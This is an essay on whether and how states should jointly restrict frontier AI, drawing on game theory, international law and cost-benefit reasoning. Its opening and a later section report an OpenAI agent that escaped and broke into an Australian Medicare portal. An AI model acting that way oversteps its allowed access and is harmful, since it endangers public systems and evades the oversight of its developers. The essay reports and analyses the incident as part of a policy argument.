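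Australia could probably have prevented this breach by itself. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* describes the portal as a legacy system, and the responsible minister has since asked for its data to be moved to a better-protected site. Prime Minister Albanese also wanted investigators to find out why government systems had missed the intrusion, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

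In the Australian incident, once the agent had gained access, only a foreign company had the evidence, and for at least 29 days that company knew about a flaw that anyone else could have used. OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledged to the inquiry that they currently decide whether to report such incidents, according to ČT24's *Austrálie zpřísní dohled nad umělou inteligencí, reaguje na incident spojený s OpenAI*. OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving its agents.

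The Australian government plans a regulator that could fine companies that fail to report incidents quickly or refuse independent tests of their models, and it intends to put a bill to parliament in 2027. Some details are less settled than the headlines suggested. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) quotes the official recommendations, which ask the government only to "consider" mandatory reporting and a new offence for companies that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent a model's harmful conduct.

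Such a law could work fairly well against OpenAI, which has staff and customers in Australia and therefore something to lose there, but it would have much less effect on a developer with neither. The incident is good evidence that harm can start in another jurisdiction, but because the damage was minor, it is not good evidence that the harm will be large.

### When most of the harm falls abroad

Suppose releasing a model would benefit its home country by 100 and cause an expected harm of 150 worldwide, 15 of it at home. The home country would gain 85 on net, so it releases the model. Other countries lose 135, and the world as a whole loses 50. If the home country had to compensate the others in full, it would lose 50 and would not release the model.

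Because only a tenth of the harm falls at home, the home country would still allow a much more dangerous release, stopping only if the total harm reached 1,000, ten times its own gain.

The problem gets worse if every country faces the same choice. Suppose ten similar countries each have a model, and each release gains the releasing country 100 but does a separate harm of 150 that all ten share equally. If all ten release their models, each country gains 100 and suffers 15 from each release, a net loss of 50. Yet a country that holds back alone gives up 100 to avoid a harm of 15. All ten would be better off if they all held back, but none has a reason to do so on its own.

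An agreement could solve this, but it would be hard to enforce. If one country breaks it, the other nine each lose 15. If those nine retaliate by releasing their own models, each loses 50 instead, so as a group they have no reason to retaliate. Barrett explains that this is a general problem when many countries share a benefit, and notes that other countries went ahead with the Kyoto climate treaty after the United States refused to join. Threats are more credible between two countries, so an agreement among many may need some other penalty.

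These conclusions depend on the assumed numbers, and nobody knows the real ones. If the expected harm were 90 instead of 150, the release would leave the world 10 better off. Forecasts of biological risk vary by far more than that, so two governments could disagree in good faith about whether releasing the same model would help or hurt the world.

The example also counts gains and harms on one scale, though the gain might be cheaper software and the harm might be deaths. Even people who agree on the probabilities may disagree about how many deaths, if any, a given economic gain can justify. The example also assumes that the whole gain stays at home. If foreigners gained 60 from using the model, the world would again be 10 better off. Open-weight models in particular may bring large benefits to other countries, because people there can use them for free.

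### Three kinds of shared protection

Protection from a pandemic is largely a public good, meaning that one person's use of it leaves no less for others and nobody can exclude anyone from it. Each country is therefore tempted to free-ride by letting the others pay for it. *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1983) showed that this temptation depends on how countries' efforts combine. In a weakest-link problem, the least careful participant determines how safe everyone is, like the lowest stretch of a sea wall. In a best-shot problem, the best single effort protects everyone. The ordinary case, total effort, lies between these, and contributions add up.

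Hirshleifer found that countries or people tend to fall less far short of what is best for everyone when the result depends on the weakest effort (a weakest-link problem) than when it depends on total effort, and further short when it depends on the single best effort (a best-shot problem). In a weakest-link problem such as maintaining a sea wall, someone who neglects their stretch floods their own house too, and can't rely on a neighbour's higher wall. In a best-shot problem, everyone can wait for somebody else to succeed. The experiments in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) strongly supported the theory.

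The problems that frontier AI makes worse differ in the same way:

| Problem | What determines protection | Kind |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Keeping dangerous weights unpublished | The least careful developer able to build such a model | Weakest link |
| Finding software flaws | All the searching that defenders do | Total effort |
| Writing a patch | The best available patch | Best shot |
| Installing a patch | Mostly each user's own effort | Partly weakest link |
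| Developing a vaccine | The most successful research team | Best shot |
| Detecting and reporting an outbreak | Mostly the country where it starts | Close to weakest link |

Flaw repair appears in three rows because its steps work differently. Finding flaws depends on total effort, which is also how *Decentralisation Conscious Players And System Reliability* (2022) classifies software testing. A patch protects only those who install it, and attackers may use an unpatched computer to reach other people's.

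Hirshleifer's result is less reassuring for open weights than it first seems. Countries take more care in weakest-link problems when carelessness would hurt them more than it saves them. In the example above, the country that publishes the model gains 100 and suffers only 15, so it has no such reason to take care. Once it publishes, other countries gain little safety by withholding equally capable models, so they have little reason left to do so. Still, only the few developers near the frontier matter here. A country whose companies are years behind can let them publish whatever they build without making anyone much less safe.

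Vaccines may be another, more hopeful exception to Hirshleifer's general result. Barrett argues that a country will often pay for a best-shot good by itself if its own benefit exceeds the whole cost. The United States stood to gain enough from a polio vaccine to justify paying for it alone. Tropical diseases have attracted much less research because they mostly harm people in poor countries. An engineered pandemic would probably threaten rich countries as well, so at least one would have a strong reason to fund a vaccine. But the vaccine might still arrive too late, and poorer countries might not get enough doses. Eradicating the disease would be a weakest-link problem, since it could return from any country that had failed to eliminate it.

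If a poor country lacks laboratories, the warning of an outbreak is delayed for everyone, but doctors elsewhere can still detect the disease when infected travellers arrive. *Transnational public goods* (Arce and Sandler, 2001) calls intermediate cases of this kind "weaker-link" problems, as distinct from pure weakest-link problems. Rich countries have a selfish reason to pay for the laboratories, and doing so may do more good than a treaty obliging the poor country to build them.

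### Whether competition lowers safeguards

Some people argue that competition between countries will weaken safeguards everywhere, because a government that regulates strictly will lose companies, investment or a military lead to one that doesn't. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) gives evidence that politicians reason this way. In May 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state regulation of AI. Its supporters warned that the country would otherwise lose to China. Companies have some leverage too. OpenAI and Anthropic told the Australian inquiry that the country would need to change its copyright laws to encourage companies to invest in data centres and train models there. Australian security agencies also want frontier companies to train models locally, because they hope this will give the government "access and influence".

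The record only partly supports this argument. The American moratorium never became law. Australia refused to exempt the two companies from copyright, ČT24 reports, and is now preparing stricter safety rules. Both companies say they would welcome a duty to report incidents. China, the rival that American opponents of regulation most often cite, has imposed rules on algorithms and training data, according to The Indian Express.

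Competition doesn't lower safeguards everywhere, but the counterexamples are weaker evidence about the countries that matter most. Australia has no frontier developer to drive away. Some of China's rules, such as the requirement to label AI-generated content, have little to do with cyberattacks or biological weapons. The American moratorium may have failed for reasons unrelated to safety. It remains plausible that competition lowers safeguards in the United States and China, where governments believe they have a lead to win or lose.

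Abiri argues that giving up regulation doesn't secure a lasting lead, because the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine to two percent in thirteen months. He adds that good rules can help innovation by reducing uncertainty, though much of the research he relies on concerns environmental regulation. His argument is awkward for supporters of international restriction. If strict rules benefit the country that adopts them, it should adopt them whatever its rivals do, and persuading its own politicians may be enough. An agreement is more necessary if Abiri is wrong and each country gains by relaxing its rules while the others keep theirs.

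### Where joint action is necessary

Better national defence is enough, or nearly enough, when the country at risk can fix the weakness itself. Australia, for example, did not need a treaty to replace an old portal. The government's Protective Security Policy Framework calls security fundamentals the state's "most effective defence" in the frontier AI era, and iTnews' *Gov urges agencies to fix security basics before buying into frontier AI* reports the same priority. Kratsios's case for building capacity at home is strongest for weaknesses of this kind. Many countries lack the staff or money to follow such advice, but they need help with their defences more than they need a limit on foreign models.

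Preventing remote misuse of AI models requires action by the few countries that host the leading companies, and each can begin with its own laws. Victims in other countries depend on those laws, so they also need prompt warnings. Outbreak reporting depends more on cooperation, because no country can inspect another's hospitals without its consent. Limiting the risk from open weights requires joint action by all countries whose developers could publish an equally dangerous model.

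None of this shows that governments should restrict frontier AI. Barrett's *Why Cooperate?* distinguishes mutual restraint, in which states agree on what not to do, from sharing costs and setting common standards. Countries could jointly fund disease surveillance and open-source software maintenance, or require companies to report incidents to foreign victims, without limiting which models anyone may build or release. They could also adopt common rules for screening DNA orders, which would restrict some purchases but not AI.

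Other measures are less able to replace restraint when a model's weights are open, because nobody can recall the weights once they are published. But an agreement to hold back works only if it covers everyone who could publish a similar model. In the example with a single release, an agreement that prevented the release would leave the world better off by 50. If a developer outside the agreement then published an equivalent model, the home country would have given up much of its gain of 100, and the world would still suffer most of the harm.

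## What international law requires and allows

International law forbids governments from developing biological weapons and requires them to stop private individuals from doing so. Governments also have a duty to take reasonable care that activities on their territory don't seriously harm other countries. But no global rule requires governments to license frontier models, and states disagree about whether the duty of care binds them in cyberspace.

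### Fumes, mines and a pulp mill

The duty of care comes from disputes such as the one over a privately owned smelter at Trail, in Canada, whose fumes damaged land across the American border in the 1920s and 1930s. UNIDIR's *Due diligence in early practice, the International Law Commission agenda and cyberspace* (2026), an overview by the UN's disarmament research institute, summarises the arbitrators' 1941 ruling that no state may use its territory, or let others use it, to cause significant injury in another state. Lawyers call this the no-harm rule, but it doesn't require a state to guarantee that no harm occurs. The state owes due diligence, meaning reasonable steps to prevent serious harm.

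In the Corfu Channel case of 1949, the International Court of Justice (ICJ) held Albania responsible after mines in its waters damaged two British warships and killed 44 sailors. The Court did not establish who had laid the mines, but ruled against Albania because it knew about them and gave no warning. UNIDIR draws two conditions from the judgment. The state must know of the danger, and it must have a real possibility of preventing or reducing the harm.

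In the Pulp Mills case, Argentina complained that Uruguay had authorised mills on a river the two countries share. The International Court of Justice (2010) found by thirteen votes to one that Uruguay had broken its procedural duties under a 1975 treaty, which included notifying Argentina. By eleven votes to three, it found no breach of the treaty's substantive duties, such as preventing pollution. Argentina wanted the working mill dismantled, but the court only declared that Uruguay had breached its procedural duties.

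The International Law Commission (2001), a UN body of legal experts, turned these ideas into draft articles on preventing cross-border harm from hazardous activities. Under the articles, a state must assess the risk of such an activity before authorising it. It must then notify the countries likely to be harmed and wait up to six months for their reply before authorising the activity. Those countries can demand consultations but cannot veto the activity. The International Law Commission's *Prevention of transboundary damage from hazardous activities* (2015) lists no treaty based on the articles. The articles bind states only where they reflect customary law, which arises from what states consistently do because they believe the law requires it.

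### Testing a state that hosts a frontier developer

Another country might accuse the United States of failing to take due care over an escaped agent, like the one that entered Australia's Medicare statistics portal, or over the release of a model that helps people make biological weapons.

A complaining state would have to show that the American government knew of the danger or should have known. OpenAI knew of the Medicare intrusion, but a company's knowledge is not automatically its government's. Knowledge is easier to show for a new model, because OpenAI publicly rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity and the executive order of June 2026 invites companies to show the government their models before release. The International Law Commission extends the duty to identifying dangerous activities, so a government can't protect itself by declining to look. Oyarzábal, a member of the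 Commission, argues in *Statement by Mario Oyarzábal on the First Report on Due Diligence* (2026) that better technology raises the standard of what a state ought to know.

The harm must also be foreseeable. American agencies signed the Five Eyes warning in June, so the United States could hardly claim that AI-driven intrusions were unforeseeable. Biological misuse is foreseeable too, though nobody knows how likely it is. The Commission says that a state may have to act against serious or irreversible damage before the science is certain.

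The harm must also be "significant", which the Commission takes to mean more than detectable but not necessarily serious. The Medicare intrusion did so little damage that it probably falls short. A biological catastrophe could qualify even if it was unlikely, because the Commission considers probability and size together and expressly includes a low probability of disaster. If a court accepted the more pessimistic expert forecasts of AI-enabled epidemics, it would surely call the risk significant. But the forecasts vary enormously, so the United States could dispute them.

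Capacity is the easiest part to establish, since the United States cut off foreigners' access to two Anthropic models with a single order. It would also struggle to argue that its own laws prevent it from doing more. In the 1870s, arbitrators heard American claims against Britain over the *Alabama*, a warship that a private British shipyard had built for the Confederacy. They criticised Britain for overlooking a neutral state's duty to amend inadequate laws. However, the case rested on a specific treaty, and according to *Cyber Operations and the Status of Due Diligence Obligations in International Law* (Kenny, 2023), the arbitrators' view of due diligence never won general acceptance. With open-weight models, a state loses the capacity to cut off access once the developer publishes the weights.

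Which measures are reasonable depends on the danger, and the Commission demands much more care for exceptionally hazardous activities. For a frontier model, reasonable measures might include independent tests, protection against theft and prompt warnings to foreign victims. A ban would be necessary only if nothing milder kept the risk tolerable. If the 2001 articles applied in full, though, the American refusal to require licences would be hard to defend, because the articles call for prior authorisation. The notification rule would also suit frontier AI poorly, because almost every country is potentially affected and a six-month wait could use up most or all of the lead that closed models have over open-weight ones.

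It is doubtful whether the articles cover AI models at all. They apply only to harm from an activity's physical consequences, not from a later policy decision. The Commission explains that stockpiling weapons is hazardous because the stockpile might explode, not because somebody might decide to fire them. By the same reasoning, the articles cover a laboratory that might leak a virus, but probably not a chatbot that a terrorist might consult. An escaped AI agent is a closer fit, since nobody decides to attack, but it would have to do something physical, such as shut down a power station.

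Corfu Channel is less restrictive about how the harm arises, but a claimant would still have to prove causation. International Law Blog's *Artificial intelligence causation and state responsibility in cyberspace* (2026) separates this into a factual question (would the harm have happened anyway?) and a legal one (is the link direct and foreseeable enough to justify responsibility?). Marginal risk bears on the factual question, because a claimant can't easily show that a model made the difference if the attacker could have done the same with another company's model.

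*ICJ clarifies the legal duty of States to safeguard the climate* (2025), a summary by the law firm Clifford Chance, reports that under the ICJ's 2025 advisory opinion on climate change, states must take stringent care to prevent significant harm to the climate, even though the causes of that harm are diffuse. A claimant could argue that states hosting frontier developers also contribute to a common danger. But the Court was interpreting environmental law, and the opinion does not settle whether its reasoning extends to software.

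### What the Biological Weapons Convention covers

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has nearly 190 parties, including the United States, China and Russia. Article I forbids them to develop, produce, stockpile or acquire biological agents or toxins of types and in quantities that have no peaceful justification. It also forbids weapons and equipment designed to use these agents or toxins for hostile purposes. Because the ban covers agents "whatever their origin or method of production", it applies to a pathogen designed by AI.

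A general-purpose model does not itself fall under Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention, because it is neither an agent nor a toxin and was not designed to deliver one. A government that used the model to design a biological weapon would breach the article because it was developing a weapon, as would a government that trained a model specifically for that work.

Article III of the Biological Weapons Convention forbids states to transfer the banned items to anyone, or to help any state or international organisation obtain them. A government that knowingly gave a model to another country's biological weapons programme would break this rule. Ordinary commercial release is very different, because the company isn't the state and doesn't know what each customer will do. The ban on assistance also doesn't mention help to private individuals.

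Article IV of the Biological Weapons Convention gives supporters of restriction a stronger argument. It requires each party to take "any necessary measures" to prohibit and prevent the development of biological weapons on its territory or anywhere under its jurisdiction or control. If tests showed that a model would let many people make such weapons, a party could reasonably conclude that it had to require safeguards. But the duty concerns weapons developed in those places. If someone in Brazil used an American model to make a weapon there, Article IV would clearly oblige Brazil to prevent it, but it is much less clear that the United States would have the same duty. The Convention therefore gives weaker support for restricting a model because of weapons it could help people make abroad.

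Opponents of restriction can cite Article X of the Biological Weapons Convention. The parties promise the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and scientific information for peaceful purposes, and must avoid hampering one another's economic or technological development. A poorer country could object that a general ban on exporting biological AI tools breaks this promise. A narrow control on tools for altering dangerous viruses would be easier to defend.

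The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors and no system for verifying compliance. The Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons programme after joining. Negotiations on a verification protocol collapsed in 2001, when the United States rejected the draft. A party may complain to the Security Council, but this has achieved little. When Russia demanded an investigation of alleged American-backed weapons work in Ukraine in 2022, only China voted with it.

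Work on AI within the Convention has so far been mostly about advice and monitoring, and has not changed what the Convention prohibits. In 2022 the parties set up a working group whose tasks include considering a mechanism to review new science and technology. President Trump told the UN General Assembly in September 2025 that the United States would pioneer an AI system to verify compliance. INHR's *Recommendations to Governments on Mitigating AIxBio Risks* (2025), which organisations from the United States, China, Russia and India endorsed, suggests that the parties consider how to get expert support on biological hazards from AI. It separately asks governments to consider, as a matter of national policy, when to limit access to the weights of models with dangerous biological abilities.

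### Resolution 1540

The Convention binds states rather than terrorists and other private actors, a gap the Security Council partly closed in 2004 with Resolution 1540. The resolution requires every UN member, including those outside the Convention, to pass and enforce laws against private actors making, acquiring or using nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and against helping or financing attempts to do so. States must also refrain from supporting these actors and control related materials at their borders.

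"Related materials" include technology that could be used to design these weapons, but only if a relevant treaty or arrangement covers it or a state has put it on its own control list. A state could therefore bring a biological design tool within its duties under the resolution by listing it, but the resolution does not require it to do so.

UN Security Council Resolution 1540 doesn't mention cyber weapons. The Council was adding to treaties that already restricted nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and no comparable treaty exists for hacking tools, which many governments use themselves. Defenders also use many of these tools, so it would be hard to define what to ban. The resolution binds states not to tolerate a private biological weapons laboratory, but it covers a ransomware gang only if the gang is also pursuing nuclear, chemical or biological weapons.

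### The UN norms for cyberspace

States have agreed on voluntary norms for cyberspace. In 2015 a UN group of government experts said that states should not knowingly let others use their territory for internationally wrongful acts in cyberspace. According to UNIDIR, a second report in 2021 said this norm applies when a state is "aware" of such an act or has "been notified in good faith". The state should then take reasonable and feasible steps to stop the act, but need not monitor everything on its networks. Under another norm, states should try to prevent the spread of malicious hacking tools. A general-purpose model that finds flaws for defenders as well as attackers is not obviously such a tool.

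Some states and scholars think that due diligence already binds states in cyberspace, because the general duty stated in Corfu Channel applies there too. Kenny disagrees, arguing that the Court has always attached due diligence to a more specific rule. In Corfu Channel it was the right of ships to pass through the strait, and in Pulp Mills it was a treaty and environmental law. He adds that governments deliberately called the cyber norm voluntary. Defenders of a binding duty reply that other rules, such as those protecting human rights, already oblige states to prevent many cyber harms, whatever the obligation is called.

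Kenny's account of what states had agreed by 2023 is the better one, because they labelled the text non-binding and it is hard to find a binding promise in it. But the law may be changing. In 2025 the International Law Commission began a general study of due diligence under Penelope Ridings, who has asked whether the International Court of Justice has made it possible to recognise a general duty not to harm other states' rights and interests. Oyarzábal warns that environmental rules may fit other fields badly and calls for a careful comparison first.

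If the host state has broken a binding duty, the victim state can respond with proportionate countermeasures, such as suspending a treaty obligation it owes the host state. If the duty is only a voluntary norm, the victim state can only take measures that are lawful anyway, such as protests.

The UN's cyber talks have not settled how these norms apply to frontier AI. *AI In Cyber And The UN's Role In Competitive Global Disorder* reports that a working group open to all states acknowledged in its final report that AI makes attacks easier. The United States and Israel opposed discussing the subject in depth, arguing that it lay outside the group's mandate.

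### Whether the Security Council could act

The Security Council could legally go much further. The UN Charter lets it decide what counts as a threat to the peace and then impose binding measures. The threat doesn't have to come from an army, and nothing in the Charter excludes disease or software. In September 2014, the Council adopted Resolution 2177, which called the extent of the Ebola outbreak in Africa a threat to international peace and security.

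But the Ebola resolution is a limited precedent for restricting AI. The disease was already killing people, and the affected governments wanted help. The resolution called on states to lift travel restrictions and send aid, without imposing new binding duties. A restriction on frontier models would address a partly hypothetical danger and burden unwilling countries. Resolution 1540 is a better precedent for the legal form, because it imposed general duties before any terrorist had used a nuclear weapon. The Council could similarly require all states to criminalise the use of AI for biological weapons, though many national laws already cover this.

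Any of the five permanent members can veto such a resolution, and two of them, the United States and China, host the leading developers. The Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain from Council votes on peaceful settlement, but not from votes on binding measures. The Council can be slow to agree even in a shared emergency. In 2020 it took until July to adopt a resolution on COVID-19, partly because the United States and China disagreed about mentioning the World Health Organization. The United States rejected global regulation of AI at the Council's September 2026 meeting, so a binding restriction looks unlikely unless a disaster changes the US position.

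### Borders, consent and trade

Without a Security Council decision, states can generally take on new obligations only by consent. A treaty between Europe and Japan couldn't impose a compute cap on China. International courts also need the consent of the states involved to hear a case. The United States withdrew its general acceptance of the ICJ's jurisdiction in the 1980s, and the People's Republic of China has never given one. Australia could therefore have a good legal claim against either and still find no court to hear it. The Trail Smelter dispute went to arbitration because Canada and the United States agreed to it.

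A state may often make laws about conduct abroad, for instance when its own citizens are responsible or the harm occurs on its territory. It may not enforce those laws inside another country without that country's permission. Australia could make it a crime to let an AI agent break into Australian systems from California, but it could not send police to search OpenAI's offices. Australia could more practically apply pressure through access to its market, as the EU does in its AI Act. *Forging Global Cooperation on AI Risks* (Rice and Lindsey Curtet, 2025) describes the Act as having extraterritorial reach.

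World Trade Organization rules limit export bans and discrimination between trading partners. The rules bind governments, so a company that chooses its own early users doesn't break them. A government order barring chip exports to some countries might break them, unless an exception applies. One exception covers measures that a state considers necessary for its essential security, in circumstances that include war or another "emergency in international relations". Another covers measures that carry out UN Charter obligations to maintain peace, so a binding Security Council resolution would greatly strengthen the legal case for a trade restriction.

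The United States holds that each state judges for itself whether the WTO's security exception applies. A WTO panel rejected that view in 2019, in a dispute between Russia and Ukraine, ruling that panels can check whether an emergency exists. A long-term fear of future AI might fail that test. However, the losing side can block a final ruling by appealing, because the WTO's appeal body has had too few judges to hear cases since late 2019. Trade law therefore discourages some restrictions but does not reliably stop them.

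### What would need a new agreement

States must not possess biological weapons and must prevent their citizens from obtaining them. Existing law gives states good reason to require safeguards on an AI model that would seriously undermine that effort. A state that knows of a grave danger arising on its territory should warn those at risk, but in cyberspace it can still argue that this expectation is political and not legally binding.

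A government may do much more than the law requires. Within its own jurisdiction, it can require licences for large training runs, cap compute or forbid the publication of certain model weights, and it can agree with partners to do the same. It can also make safety tests a condition of selling a model in its market, if its trade commitments allow this or an exception applies.

A state would have to accept a compute cap or foreign inspections of a developer's premises only if it agreed to them or the UN Security Council required them. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention, which Rice and Lindsey Curtet call the first binding international treaty on AI, doesn't set such limits. They also caution that global governance is slow and costly, so not every cross-border effect justifies it.

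An agreement on warnings could be much narrower. States could agree to make companies report a serious foreign intrusion to their own government within, say, 72 hours, and to have that government alert the victim's government. The Corfu Channel judgment placed a duty to warn on a government that knew of the danger, but in the Medicare case it was a company that knew about the intrusion. The agreement would have filled that gap.

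## When a shared risk justifies restriction

International law lets states restrict frontier AI much more than it requires them to. Whether they should is partly a moral question, because the restrictions fall mostly on people who have done nothing wrong. A ban on publishing a model's weights keeps them from terrorists, but also from a hospital's security team and from a university that can't afford a commercial model. A serious danger does not by itself justify denying these legitimate users access.

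### Six tests

A restriction should pass six tests before a shared risk can justify it.

| Test | Question |
| --- | --- |
| Seriousness | Is the expected harm large, counting rare disasters? |
| Marginal risk | How much of that harm do the restricted models add? |
| Effectiveness | Would the restriction reduce the harm, after subtracting any new dangers it creates? |
| Least restrictive means | Could a milder measure achieve about as much? |
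| Fair distribution of burdens | Do those who pay also cause the danger or share the benefit, or does someone compensate them? |
| Legitimate decision-making | Do the people affected have a say, and can they hold the decision-makers to account? |

More intrusive restrictions should face a stricter version of the tests. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists who see AI as a "normal technology", call a government's action extraordinary if it responds to harm that people anticipate but have not yet seen, restricts people who aren't directly responsible, or bypasses normal law-making. The more of these features an action has, the stronger its justification must be. A licensing treaty based on forecasts of bioterrorism would respond to anticipated harm and restrict companies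 instead of terrorists, though parliaments could still ratify it in the normal way.

### How much harm there is, and how much AI adds

Cyber risk passes the seriousness test mainly because attacks are so frequent. Most victims recover, and there is much less evidence that an attack could cause a catastrophe, such as a national power failure lasting months. Biological attacks are extremely rare, but a single one could kill millions of people.

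The evidence of marginal risk is stronger for cyber. The newest models solved a simulated network that their predecessor could not. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that automated tools have been "superhuman" at finding flaws for years. Fuzzers, for example, feed software strange inputs until it crashes. Anyone could download these tools, and people came to use them mainly for defense. That is a good precedent for flaw-finding, but a fuzzer doesn't choose a target, write an exploit and then move through a company's network.

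Because open-weight models follow the frontier so closely on cyber tasks, a limit on closed models alone would mostly postpone the danger.

The marginal biological risk is harder to establish, because the one large trial with novices found no clear benefit and nobody has repeated it with 2026 models. *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), an earlier essay by Narayanan and Kapoor, underrates what a model can do when it argues that bioterrorism is no more an AI risk than an internet risk, since information about such weapons is already online. A model can suggest why a particular experiment failed, which a web page usually can't, but that help matters much more to someone who can already run the experiment.

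### A break-even calculation

Suppose, using invented figures, that a restriction costs the world $150 billion a year and a catastrophe would cost $15 trillion. The restriction breaks even if it lowers the catastrophe's yearly probability by one percentage point, because 1 percent of $15 trillion is $150 billion.

That reduction has to be net of any risk the restriction adds by weakening defence. Let *r* be the probability it removes by hindering attackers, *w* the probability it adds by hindering defenders, *L* the loss from a catastrophe and *C* the yearly cost. The restriction pays if

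(r − w) × L > C

| Removed by hindering attackers (r) | Added by weakening defence (w) | Net reduction | Yearly benefit | Benefit minus cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.0 point | 0 | 1.0 point | $150 billion | 0 |
| 1.5 points | 0.2 points | 1.3 points | $195 billion | $45 billion |
| 1.5 points | 0.7 points | 0.8 points | $120 billion | −$30 billion |

One percentage point is a lot compared with the forecasts of biological risk. Experts surveyed in 2025 thought more capable AI would raise the yearly chance of a major human-caused epidemic by 1.2 points, so the restriction would have to prevent five-sixths of that increase to justify its cost. The second group of forecasters put the total risk from all human causes at only 0.2 percent. By that estimate, preventing every such epidemic would be worth $30 billion a year, a fifth of what the restriction costs.

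Even these comparisons use a loss figure that favors the restriction. The 2025 survey counted any epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths. At $10 million per death, 100,000 deaths cost $1 trillion, less than the $15 trillion used in the comparisons.

It makes more sense to judge cyber risk by ordinary yearly losses than to wait for one catastrophe. Suppose attacks cost the world $1 trillion a year. A restriction that costs $150 billion a year then has to cut losses by 15 percent to break even. If it prevents 20 percent of losses but adds 10 percent by slowing repairs, it saves $100 billion, which is less than it costs. Weakened defence is a bigger problem in cybersecurity than in biology, because anyone who maintains software can use a model that finds flaws, whereas few people need help altering a virus.

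### Irreversible harm

The risk of irreversible harm can justify delaying a decision that looks good on average. In *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (2008), the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein gives two reasons for treating such harm differently. People may lose something irreplaceable, such as a species, and they lose the chance to choose differently once they know more. Economists call the value of keeping that chance "option value", and Sunstein argues that governments should pay an "irreversibility premium" to preserve that chance.

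Publishing a model's weights is irreversible, while a developer that holds them back can still publish later. Suppose publication would bring benefits of $100 billion, but there is a 10 percent chance that the model is dangerous and will cause $600 billion of harm. Publishing now is worth $40 billion on average (100 − 0.1 × 600), so it is better than never publishing. But if a year of tests would show whether the model is dangerous, and the delay would reduce the benefits to $80 billion, waiting is better still. The developer would then publish only if the model was safe, which is worth $72 billion on average (0.9 × 80).

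The delay is worthwhile only if people learn something from it. If the tests were inconclusive and the developer published anyway, the year would have cost $20 billion for no benefit. This weakens the argument for delay on biological grounds. Biological harm is the most clearly irreversible, but a large enough trial with novices might take longer than the useful life of the models it tests. Cyber tests are much quicker, and defenders can use the time to repair flaws even if the tests are inconclusive.

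### Unknown probabilities

Forecasts of biological catastrophe vary so much that an average may mean very little. Sunstein's 2024 essay *‘We simply do not know’* discusses situations where people can list the possible outcomes but can't assign probabilities to them. A break-even calculation still works if the uncertainty has narrow enough bounds. If analysts agree only that the $150 billion restriction would lower the yearly risk by between 1.2 and 3 points, its benefits exceed its cost anywhere in that range. If their range is 0.01 to 3 points, the calculation can't show whether the restriction is worth its cost.

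One rule for such cases is maximin, which means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The essay describes Stephen Gardiner's defence of this rule, which builds on the work of the philosopher John Rawls. Gardiner would use maximin when the threat is realistic, the probabilities are unknown, the worst outcome is unacceptable and people care little about what they give up by avoiding it.

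An engineered pandemic arguably meets every condition except that avoiding the risk must mean giving up little. Sunstein notes that eliminating AI's worst cases would also mean losing extraordinary gains in health, safety and money. He still thinks strong protection against a possible catastrophe is reasonable if waiting would be imprudent, but he wants regulators to compare the severity of the worst case with the loss from avoiding it. That comparison favours limiting specialised tools for altering viruses over limiting every frontier model. The comparison matters less for everyday cyberattacks, which are common enough for analysts to estimate how often they succeed.

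Kapoor and Narayanan reject cost-benefit analysis of AI catastrophes because there are no similar past events or precise models to base the probabilities on. They prefer policies that remain useful, or at least harmless, if the assumptions behind them are wrong. Unlike a compute cap, better disease surveillance clearly meets this standard.

### Precaution on both sides

Under precautionary principles, governments should not wait for proof before acting. The mildest well-known version, in the UN's 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment, holds that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone "cost-effective measures" against serious or irreversible damage (quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*). This version still requires a measure to be worth its cost.

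*The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein 2006) proposes a precautionary principle for disasters. Sunstein argues that people sometimes fail to appreciate how much a catastrophic loss matters even when it is unlikely, and that politicians delay when the burdens of prevention come now and the benefits much later. Both arguments apply well to engineered pandemics. In *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006), he recommends "buying an option" to prevent an irreversible harm later if regulators don't know how large or likely it is. A law that lets a government halt the publication of model weights, without yet halting it, would be such an option.

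Precaution can also count against restriction. Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, rejects strong versions of the principle, which demand regulation without evidence that significant harm is likely. He calls them "literally paralyzing" because regulation also creates risks. The principle therefore forbids both regulating and not regulating. A limit on biological AI could delay a vaccine in a natural pandemic that kills millions, and a state might go to war to enforce a compute cap. Supporters of a restriction therefore have to consider the harms it might cause as well as those it might prevent.

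### The vulnerable world hypothesis

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom makes the most ambitious argument for global control of dangerous technology. He compares inventing things to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. So far people have drawn white balls, which are beneficial, and grey ones, which do some harm. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

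Bostrom imagines that anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. He thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million would want to use it and could not be deterred. Among eight billion people, that would be more than 8,000 potential attackers. Dissuading half of them would not help much, because the rest could still destroy thousands of cities.

Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, governments can't reliably stop individuals before they act, no institution reliably solves global problems, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them. Bostrom defines devastation as an event at least as bad as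 the death of 15 percent of humanity, or the loss of more than half of world output for over a decade. He doesn't claim the hypothesis is true, but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

An easily made pathogen could be what Bostrom calls a "black ball", a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Frontier AI might help people find one. A single country that failed to control its laboratories would then endanger all the others, so Bostrom argues that protection would require strong global governance as well as policing. He also doubts that governments can safely wait for a clear warning, because it may come only days ahead and agreements may take decades.

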